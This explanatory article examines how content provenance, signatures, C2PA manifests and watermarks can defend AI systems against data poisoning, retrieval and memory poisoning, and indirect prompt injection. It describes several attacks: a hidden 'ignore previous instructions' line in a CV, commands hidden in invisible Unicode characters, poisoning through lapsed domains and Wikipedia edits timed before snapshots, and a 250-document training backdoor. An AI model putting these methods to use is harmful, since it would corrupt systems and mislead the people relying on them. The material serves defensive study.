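# Content provenance and agent identity as defences against data-borne attacks on AI systems

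## What are data-borne attacks, and what can a verified origin prove?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Strangers wrote most of the material they use. Developers train the models on web pages, books and code, search tools give them documents during a conversation, and users increasingly connect them to their email, files and bank accounts. A data-borne attack exploits this dependence on outside content by planting a false fact or a command in something the system will later learn from, retrieve or read, without changing the operator's instructions.

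One defence against data-borne attacks is to have software check origins before an AI system relies on a document or carries out a request. The software checks where the document came from (its provenance), or which agent is making the request and on whose behalf. Software updates and secure websites have depended on similar checks for decades. How much the checks help here depends on the kind of attack and on what a verified origin can prove.

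### Four routes of attack

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The user makes a request, the model proposes a tool call such as "search the inbox", ordinary software runs the call, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it shapes the next call. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence for such agents, separates read-only tools from state-changing ones, which send messages, move money, edit files or grant access. Before it makes a state-changing call, an agent usually has to read a lot of outside content, most of which has no connection to the user.

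Attackers can poison a model's training data before anyone uses the model. They publish text where a developer's crawler will collect it, and training on that text alters the model itself. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of attacks, cites evidence that larger models may be more susceptible to this than smaller ones.

Poisoned retrieval sources take effect later, when a system looks something up. Many systems answer questions by fetching passages from a search index and placing them in the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can publish on a site that the index covers, or upload a file to a company wiki that an agent indexes automatically. Franklin and colleagues review experiments in which only a handful of planted documents in a large collection steered the answers to chosen questions. The planted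 text does not need to contain a command. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) gives the example of a fabricated search result, written in the flat style of a news agency, that misstates what New Zealand's abortion law permits.

A third target is the memory that agents keep between sessions. A malicious record that looks harmless can stay there until a later query retrieves it. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues describe, attackers who poisoned a very small share of the stored records succeeded more than 80% of the time and left the agent's other behaviour largely unchanged. Another group planted records by talking to the agent, without direct access to its memory.

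The fastest route is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads while doing a task for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system does so.

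Franklin and colleagues themselves sort attacks by the part of the agent that each one targets, and arrive at six classes of "trap":

- Content injection traps target perception. They hide commands in page code, image data or formatting that software parses and people never see.
- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, often with no command at all. Authoritative or emotive wording tilts the agent's summary.
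- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning, and include poisoned indexes and memories.
- Behavioural control traps target action, for instance by making an agent send private files to the attacker.
- Systemic traps target many agents at once. A fabricated financial report might set trading agents selling to one another, or one person might run a crowd of fake agents to swing a group decision.
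- Human-in-the-loop traps target the overseer, perhaps by wearing a reviewer down with approval requests.

The evidence for these classes is uneven. Franklin wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, but the paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. Even in the well-studied classes, attacks often succeed only partly. In one benchmark, simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers completed their goals far less often.

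### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older technologies solved a version of this problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a name. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

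David C argues that a language model has nowhere to put a barrier between instructions and data, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched web page all become one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of classical security, a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

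Developers add labels that separate the user's text from whatever a tool returned, and they train models to give the two different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts such labels as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, the classifier gave text that sounded like a user but sat inside a tool label an 87.6% probability of being user text and a 9.3% probability of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts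 to make an agent leak secrets, attackers succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the weakness into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

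P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer is still wrong 1% of the time. For single words some overlap is certain, because "the" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. For the later layers, where the model settles on an action, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. That makes the theorem weaker than it looks, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues seem the better evidence. The preprint is more useful for its exemptions. The result does not apply where trusted and untrusted text go through separate encoders, where the architecture blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, or where a program outside the model authorises tool calls.

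Training has nevertheless cut attackers' success rates substantially. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the later Opus 5, which put an attacker's chance of success at 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The fifteen-attempt figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on the browser agent worked in 129 scenarios. That is too few scenarios to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)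 reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%.

These rates are less reassuring for an agent that can move money than for a spam filter, where they would be excellent, because the attacker decides how often to try. At a 0.2% success rate, about two in every thousand attempts succeed.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop every attack either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still corrupt an agent's actions, for example through the values the agent passes to a tool, even if the agent obeys no outside instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates similar attacks on three real products, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Web agents typically number the elements of a page in order, so an attacker can predict the numbers and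 use them to make the agent click on the wrong element. A simpler example is an invoice with the wrong bank account on it, which contains no instruction that a filter could find.

### What hashes, signatures and certificates establish

If a document's contents cannot show that it is trustworthy, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Franklin and colleagues suggest that websites could use verification protocols to declare which content they intend for AI systems, and that reputation systems could score domains on their history of hosting malicious material. They raise both ideas in a short closing discussion and test neither. They also note that if agents had to disclose their identity when fetching a page, a hostile site could serve them a tailored attack.

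Hash functions are among the basic tools for checking origin, and they are old and well understood. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit of an invoice produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under a modern hash function. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two copies match, but not who made either of them. If the hash is sent in the same email as the invoice, an attacker who can replace one can replace both.

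A digital signature removes that weakness. Alice keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Her software hashes the invoice and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the exact file. An attacker without the private key cannot feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

The recipient still has to know that the public key is Alice's. They can learn this from a certificate, which is an issuer's signed statement that a given key belongs to a given name. The recipient's software keeps a trust list of issuers whose statements it accepts. C2PA, an open standard for signed provenance data, uses the same signatures, certificates and trust lists for photographs, video and other files. Authentication is the related task of establishing who is at the other end of a connection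 or behind an account, by a password or a fresh challenge that only the holder of a private key can answer.

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular key signed exactly these bytes, and a certificate adds the issuer's claim about whose key it is. Anything further is an inference. For example, how confidently we can infer "Alice meant this" from "Alice's key signed this" depends on how well Alice protects her key.

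### One invoice, four questions

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Pay the invoice that Alice sent." Alice is a supplier. Before it pays, the agent's software ought to settle four separate matters:

- Integrity: is the content unchanged since the sender signed or recorded it?
- Authenticity: does it really come from the source it names?
- Authorisation: may that source influence this payment?
- Accuracy: is what the invoice says true?

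Ma and colleagues use two requirements, integrity and authorisation, and their "integrity" includes what the list above calls authenticity. Accuracy is not one of their requirements. Cryptography does least to establish it, but it determines whether the money reaches the right account.

| Case | Intact? | From the source it names? | May that source direct this payment? | True? | Does a signature check catch it? |
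|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the agent requires Alice's signature |
| Message altered in transit | No | Not the altered part | No, for the altered part | No | Yes |
| Alice's hijacked mailbox | Yes | From her account, but not from her | Yes, as far as the request goes | No | No |
| Signed invoice from a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No |

In a forged-sender attack, the attacker writes from an unrelated address, puts Alice's name in the display field and attaches an invoice. Agents that judge by appearances do badly against this kind of deception. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tested web agents with pages that posed as a trusted entity, and the deception worked 70% of the time on one agent framework, Skyvern-AI, and 85% on another, Agent-E. A signature check does better because the attacker lacks Alice's private key, but it only helps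 if the software has a record of which key or address is Alice's and treats a missing signature as a failure. An attacker who registers a lookalike domain can still sign messages validly for that domain.

Signatures work best against the altered message, where Alice did send an invoice but someone between her and the user replaced her account number. The hash of what arrives no longer matches her signature, so the check fails.

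The hijacked mailbox is a harder case. The attacker has Alice's password, logs in as her and sends an invoice with a new account number. The message is intact and does come from Alice's account. If the mail system signs outgoing messages automatically, it signs this one too. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot forge an authenticated sender, which is reasonable for their purposes, but the hijacker doesn't need to forge anything. A separate signing key that Alice keeps off the mail account would expose the fraud if the agent required signatures from it. Otherwise the evidence has to come from outside the message, such as the account number on the user's last payment to Alice or a phone call to her.

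The stranger's invoice comes from a company the user has never heard of, but it passes every cryptographic test because the company sent it under its own name with a valid signature and a certificate from a recognised issuer. Ma and colleagues describe a close parallel, a signed advertisement with perfect integrity that the user never asked for. The invoice may even be genuine, for goods that a colleague ordered. But the user named Alice, and only comparing the verified signer with the user's request will stop the payment. Defences that track the origin of text try to automate that comparison, and agent credentials do a similar job when another agent makes the request.

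## How is provenance attached to content, and how can it be lost or misused?

Cameras and editing programs have long saved details such as a photograph's date and location inside the image file, where anyone with free software can rewrite them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls such easily edited records "non-secure" provenance. The C2PA standard adds hashes, signatures and certificates, so software can detect a rewritten record.

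An industry coalition of the same name maintains the standard. It drew on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica sold the first consumer camera with built-in support in October 2023, and Adobe's programs and some image generators now also attach C2PA data, usually under the name Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) sets out the design in version 2.3 of its technical specification, published in January. Version 2.4 followed in April.

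### From a photograph to a manifest

Suppose a journalist photographs a flooded street with a C2PA-enabled camera. The camera's software does the following:

1. It collects assertions, which are statements about the file. One might give the camera model and location, and another might contain a thumbnail of the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image and stores that as a further assertion. This is the hard binding, which ties the record to the exact bytes that the hash covers.
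3. It writes a claim, a short record that lists the assertions together with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Because the claim contains a hash of every assertion, a single signature protects them all.
5. If it is online, it can ask an outside timestamp authority to confirm that the signature existed at a particular time.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file.

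When the newspaper crops the photograph, the bytes change and the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program therefore adds a second manifest with its own hash and signature, and keeps the camera's manifest in the history. A checker compares the file with the hash in the newest manifest. Later editors can delete an assertion, such as one giving the photographer's location, but they must record the deletion and cannot reword the assertion. If the camera was offline when it signed, a later program can add a timestamp, as C2PA explains in its guidance for implementers.

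The standard also separates "created" assertions, which the signing program made or verified itself, from "gathered" ones, which it collected from elsewhere. C2PA's *Security Considerations*, which covers threats to the standard, warns that an attacker may try to get their own statement labelled "created" so that readers credit it to a well-known manufacturer.

The checking software, or validator, grades the result in three steps. A file is well-formed if the software can parse its manifest without errors. It is valid if the hashes and signature match and the certificate was in date and unrevoked. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an issuer on the validator's trust list. The difference matters because anyone can make a certificate and use it to sign a file that passes as valid. C2PA maintains a default trust list, and whoever runs a validator can add issuers to it or, for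 a closed system, accept only a few known sources.

### What a valid manifest certifies

A valid manifest shows that the statements in it have not changed since they were signed with a particular key, but not that they are true. Under its guiding principles, C2PA should avoid judging whether provenance data is good or bad. If a photographer points a C2PA camera at a television showing a fabricated scene, the camera correctly signs a real photograph of a screen, but a viewer may take it for a photograph of a real event.

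The signature may also not identify the person behind the content. Until 2024 the standard described people and organisations as actors who could sign. Since version 2.0, the default trust list has covered certificates issued to hardware and software. If Alice's accounting program attached a manifest to the PDF invoice from the earlier example, a payment agent could use it to check which program made the file and that the protected parts were intact, but not that the invoice came from Alice. She could add an identity assertion, but C2PA no longer defines how such an assertion must express identity, so its reliability would depend on the identity scheme she chose.

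Inconsistent use of the word "authenticity" makes this worse. C2PA's glossary uses it for facts that software can verify have not been tampered with, which is close to what security engineers call integrity. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use it for whether content truthfully represents events, which they stress C2PA cannot establish. They also complain that promotional material for the standard has sometimes overstated what it delivers.

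### Plain text and invisible characters

Language models mostly read text, the format C2PA handles most awkwardly. Image and PDF files have places to store extra data that the viewer never sees, but a plain text file has nowhere to store data outside the text itself.

Version 2.3 introduced a workaround that encodes the manifest as invisible characters in the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally select between visual forms of the preceding character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of a manifest into one variation selector and add them all to the text, which lets the manifest survive copying and pasting.

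In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA's scheme uses legitimate characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. They suspect that the urgency behind the scheme may have come from the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers to mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form. Unicode's reviewers had already advised against another proposal for invisible AI markers, partly because such characters may disrupt searching and text display. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA placed its characters where they are unlikely to cause these problems.

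The scheme also conflicts with a defence against indirect prompt injection. An attacker can use the same encoding to write a command that people cannot see but a model may be able to decode. A cautious developer therefore deletes invisible characters before text reaches the model, which also deletes the manifest. If the developer keeps the characters to preserve manifests, attackers can still use them to hide commands.

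Most of the conflict is resolved if ordinary software checks any manifest in the raw text and records the result separately, then deletes every invisible character before the model sees the text. This has to happen before a retrieval system splits the document into passages, because the hash covers the whole document and will not match a fragment. However, the cleaned text no longer carries a manifest, so if the agent passes it to another agent, the second one receives unsigned text.

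The problem also affects only some manifests in text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, lists three methods in version 2.4, and only one uses invisible characters. Web pages can carry a manifest in HTML tags. Source code and configuration files can carry it in a comment block, which *c2pa_structured_text*, another library, encloses in visible start and end lines. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves the invisible method for cases where no other is feasible, such as text that people paste between systems without a file.

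Manifests can themselves carry an attack, whatever the file format. According to C2PA's threat document, the specification does not require anyone to validate what is inside an assertion. A malicious assertion might contain a script that runs when a web page displays it, or a database command that runs when a search company indexes it. A language model that reads the assertion as text faces a similar risk. The signature identifies the key that signed the text but does not show whether the text contains an injected command. An agent's designer would do better to give the model only the validator's result and a few fixed fields, without any free-text assertions.

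### Removing a manifest and finding it again

C2PA offers no protection against deletion of the whole manifest, which often happens by accident. A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata, re-encoding usually discards it, and most upload systems strip it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence of forgery. If only part of a manifest is deleted, the remaining hashes no longer match and the validator can report the damage.

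An attacker who has removed a manifest can also sign the file again with a different key and different statements, and the new manifest may be valid. The checker cannot use the old signature to detect the change because it is gone, so they have to consider whether the new signer is a plausible source for the content.

C2PA uses soft bindings to recover lost manifests. A soft binding can be a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a value that software computes from the content's features, so that near copies give the same or a similar value. A watermark is a signal that software embeds in the content, for example through tiny changes to an image's pixels. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository, and someone checking content that has lost its manifest can use the fingerprint or watermark to look up the copy.

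Fingerprints are less secure than hashes because they stay roughly the same when a file is resized or compressed, whereas any change to a file changes its hash. Two different images can therefore share a fingerprint, and an attacker can try to construct such a collision. C2PA's threat document describes two risks. A fake might match the fingerprint of a genuine photograph and inherit its history, or someone might register a false history that a checker then retrieves for a genuine photograph.

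The hard binding cannot confirm that a recovered manifest belongs to a re-encoded file, because re-encoding changes the file's hash. A checker should therefore treat the manifest as a possible match and tell the user that it came from an approximate lookup. Comparing the image with the manifest's thumbnail would expose many mismatches.

### Timestamps, unprotected regions and revoked keys

C2PA (2025) says it aims to rely on established, "battle-tested" technologies. Golaszewski and colleagues agree about the cryptography, but they argue that C2PA has combined the parts badly. They analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested several validators. Their study is a preprint, and one of its authors, Neal Krawetz, had publicly criticised C2PA since at least 2024. However, they illustrate their main findings with specific images, two of which they altered themselves to show that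 validators miss the change.

Timestamps are one weak point. The signature protects the content and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp with a newer one, and validators display the new date without indicating that it may not be the original. In an example from C2PA's threat document, someone makes a significant statement on video before a related event, and an attacker re-timestamps the video so that the person appears to have spoken after the event. Including a timestamp in the signed data would make such a replacement detectable.

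Another problem comes from a privacy feature in the specification, which lets a program leave parts of a file outside the hash so that someone can remove sensitive details later without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in one of these parts. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator called Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. They suggest handling removals with an additional signature, which would let the hash cover the whole file.

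Manifests can also fail validation as they age, because the certificates used to sign them expire. A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this by showing that the program signed while its certificate was valid. But an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed and C2PA's documents describe manifests as checkable indefinitely. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, which is longer than the time between those two checks.

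Revocation is the most serious weakness, because it determines what happens after a key leaks. When an issuer learns that an attacker has a private key, it revokes the certificate, and checkers should then reject it. C2PA's threat document assumes this when it limits a thief's opportunity to the period before the revocation reaches the target's software. But the specification makes the check optional for privacy reasons, because a live check contacts a server, which can reveal that someone is looking at files from a particular signer. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which reveal less, but the specification forbids them. A program can also fetch the certificate's status when it signs, but that record cannot show a later revocation.

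The coalition's conformance programme certifies products but does not fill these gaps. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on companies' self-reports, that it examines no source code, and that certified validators sometimes return contradictory results for the same file. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, and in their view version 2.4 addressed none of the rest.

### The Nikon Z6III

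A camera can also sign false records without anyone stealing its key. Nikon added a C2PA function to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the mode accepted an image from a camera without C2PA support, and the Z6III signed the combined result as its own photograph. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aircraft.

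Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). This stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch.

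PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the fakes still passed the common checking tools after the revocation, because the tools' revocation check was switched off by default. When Horshack switched it on, the tools rejected his images. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November, later than PetaPixel's account suggests. They found that, months afterwards, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on a fake as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool's result mentioned the revocation.

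Early users also lost the credentials on their genuine photographs. C2PA allows an issuer to revoke only the signatures made after a certain date, which works well when a key is stolen on a known day. This helped little here because the flaw had existed since launch, so there were no earlier signatures to preserve. The case suggests that a camera should sign an image as its own capture only if the data came straight from its sensor, and that a validator should check revocation by default and warn the user if it cannot.

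### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on Content Credentials. Its position, as summarised in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), is that C2PA makes it easier to attribute content, but its effectiveness depends on wide adoption and it does not prevent a legitimate signer from signing misleading statements. The April 2026 paper by Golaszewski and colleagues, which has a co-author from the National Security Agency, is more cautious and advises against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. As a research paper, it does not replace the agencies' guidance.

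Nemecek and colleagues tested what happens when a signer misleads. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and used Meta's Pixel Seal to embed an invisible 256-bit watermark in the pixels of each. Detection software decodes 256 bits from an image and counts how many match the expected pattern. An unmarked image should match about half by chance, so the researchers counted a watermark as present only when more than 75% of the bits, or 192, matched. If the bits decoded from an unmarked image behaved like independent coin flips, fewer than one such image in ten trillion would reach that level.

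They then signed the watermarked images with two different manifests. The honest version recorded that Stable Diffusion XL had created the image and set the source-type field to AI-generated. The misleading version recorded an edit in a generic photo editor and left the source-type field out. Both versions passed the signature check for all 500 images. The researchers also uploaded one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. With the honest manifest attached, the site labelled the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it labelled the same pixels as human-edited and did not mention AI, because the site does not check for the watermark.

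Nemecek and colleagues understate the deception when they describe the difference as the omission of a single field, which C2PA's rules permit. The misleading manifest also names a different program and a different action, and it may not even comply with the rules. Since version 2.1, C2PA has required a standard manifest to record that a program either created or opened the file, and the template that the researchers print records neither. The checking site did not flag this.

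Their remedy is a joint check, which reads both signals and compares them:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark found? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either signal |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI origin from the watermark alone |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI origin | Yes | The signals agree |
| Yes, and it does not disclose AI origin | Yes | The signals contradict each other |

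The researchers ran the check on seven versions of the 500 images, for a total of 3,500 tests. Four versions were the plain images, the watermarked images without a manifest, and the watermarked images with each of the two manifests. For the other three, they compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot of them, then added the misleading manifest. The check classified every image correctly, including all 2,000 contradictions. After these alterations, about 90% of the watermark's bits still matched in the worst case.

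The perfect score mainly shows that one strong watermark survives mild editing, because the correct answer in each test follows directly from the two signals. The 3,500 tests reuse the same 500 pictures, and zero errors in 500 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. None of the pictures came from a camera, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate for real photographs. The researchers also knew which bit pattern to look for, whereas a public checker would need access to a detector for each company's watermark.

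The certificates were also homemade, so the manifests were valid but not trusted, and the checking site warned that it did not recognise the issuer. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They are probably right, and they describe how this could happen if someone opened an AI-generated image in Photoshop, edited it lightly and exported it. They did not test that route or the moderation systems of social media platforms, which may use other evidence.

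A determined attacker would try to remove the watermark, which this experiment did not test. Nemecek and colleagues cite work showing that generative models can strip many kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. Only the misleading manifest would then remain, and the joint check would find no contradiction. Other researchers have copied watermarks from one image to another, so an attacker could also make a real photograph look synthetic. A contradiction between the manifest and the watermark is therefore a good reason to investigate an image, but it does not show which one is wrong.

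## Can provenance records keep poisoned data out of training sets, search indexes and agent memory?

A manifest describes a single file, and a person who doubts a photograph can take the time to check it. But developers assembling a training set have to decide whether to include each of billions of files that nobody will look at. Search indexes and agent memories also keep accepting new material while the system is in use. A poisoned document that gets past the check once can do damage for as long as the system keeps it.

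### Web addresses that change hands

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images themselves, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker can exploit this delay. When the owner of a domain on the list stops paying for it and it lapses, the attacker buys it and puts a different image at the old address. The maintainer saw the original image, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the replacement, paired with the original caption. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

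"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that $60 spent on lapsed domains would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such old lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025%), and a model trained on the result misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

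A maintainer can stop this attack by hashing each image on first collecting it and publishing the hash beside the address, so that the download program can discard any image that doesn't match. This works if the maintainer is honest and collected the image before the attacker took over the domain. Six of the datasets adopted such hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The hash has to cover the image itself, and the download program has to check it. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a larger list, had already published hashes, but only of the address and caption, which the attacker doesn't change. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes of the images, but nearly all the download scripts didn't check them.

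However, a hash check also rejects images that their owners have only resized or compressed. In 2023 the researchers again downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, although the researchers had searched this dataset for attacks and found none. Fingerprints would tolerate resizing, but an attacker could deliberately create a different image with the same fingerprint.

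### An edit just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers complete snapshots instead, which many developers use for training. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues' second attack, frontrunning, therefore depends on making the edit shortly before the snapshot software copies the article. An attacker can estimate that time because the software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, publishes the start time. If the software reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will reach that article about nine hours into the next one.

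Most of the researchers' predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time. Around 32% of the reversions in their data came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2%. They used only past records because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. They expect that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

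Hashes don't help here, because the curator computes them after the malicious edit. A matching hash shows only that a downloaded snapshot is the same as the curator's, which already contains the poisoned text. A signature from Wikimedia would also be valid, and a label naming Wikipedia as the source would be correct. The case resembles the invoice from Alice's hijacked mailbox, which also arrived unaltered from the account it named.

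Delaying release works better. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply its trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The curator would need each page's full edit history, which is much richer provenance than a hash. Articles with few editors would remain exposed. Neither defence is available for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the open web, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to correct it.

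### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor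 (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does), so that the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on example conversations, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed also changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

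This is a problem for any provenance filter that lets a small share of its data through unchecked. Suppose a developer verifies the origin of 99.9% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and accepts the rest because it contains useful material. That leaves 260 million unverified tokens, about 600 times what the attack needs, and a sensible attacker will put every poisoned document among them.

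A filter that examines every document and catches 99% of the poisoned ones does better. The attacker would have to plant about 25,000 documents to get 250 through. That is a serious obstacle, but a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant documents without raising the number needed. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot find out what the filter accepts and plant only documents that pass.

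Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but few attackers would have much use for it. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers give a model before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Their models are also small by current standards. I would not infer from the study that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot, but it does show that a low percentage of unverified data is a poor reason for confidence.

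Provenance records are probably most practical in fine-tuning. The datasets are small, and developers often commission them from contractors, so the developer can record who wrote each example. If an example turns out to be poisoned, the developer can remove everything else by the same person.

### Signed datasets and signed models

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* proposes manifests for datasets, training software and finished models to help prevent poisoning. A dataset's manifest can hold one hash for a single large file or a list of hashes for millions of small ones, and the model's manifest can name the dataset as an ingredient. If someone later breaks into a server and alters the data, or swaps the model file on a download site, the changed file will no longer match the hash in its manifest.

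C2PA defines data poisoning more broadly than that, and includes adding malicious data to a training set. Checking a signature can only reveal additions made after signing. If a developer signs a Wikipedia snapshot taken before malicious edits were reverted, or a crawl containing 250 planted documents, the poisoned dataset gets a valid manifest. C2PA is therefore wrong to suggest that training a model on protected data with protected software is enough for "secure predictions".

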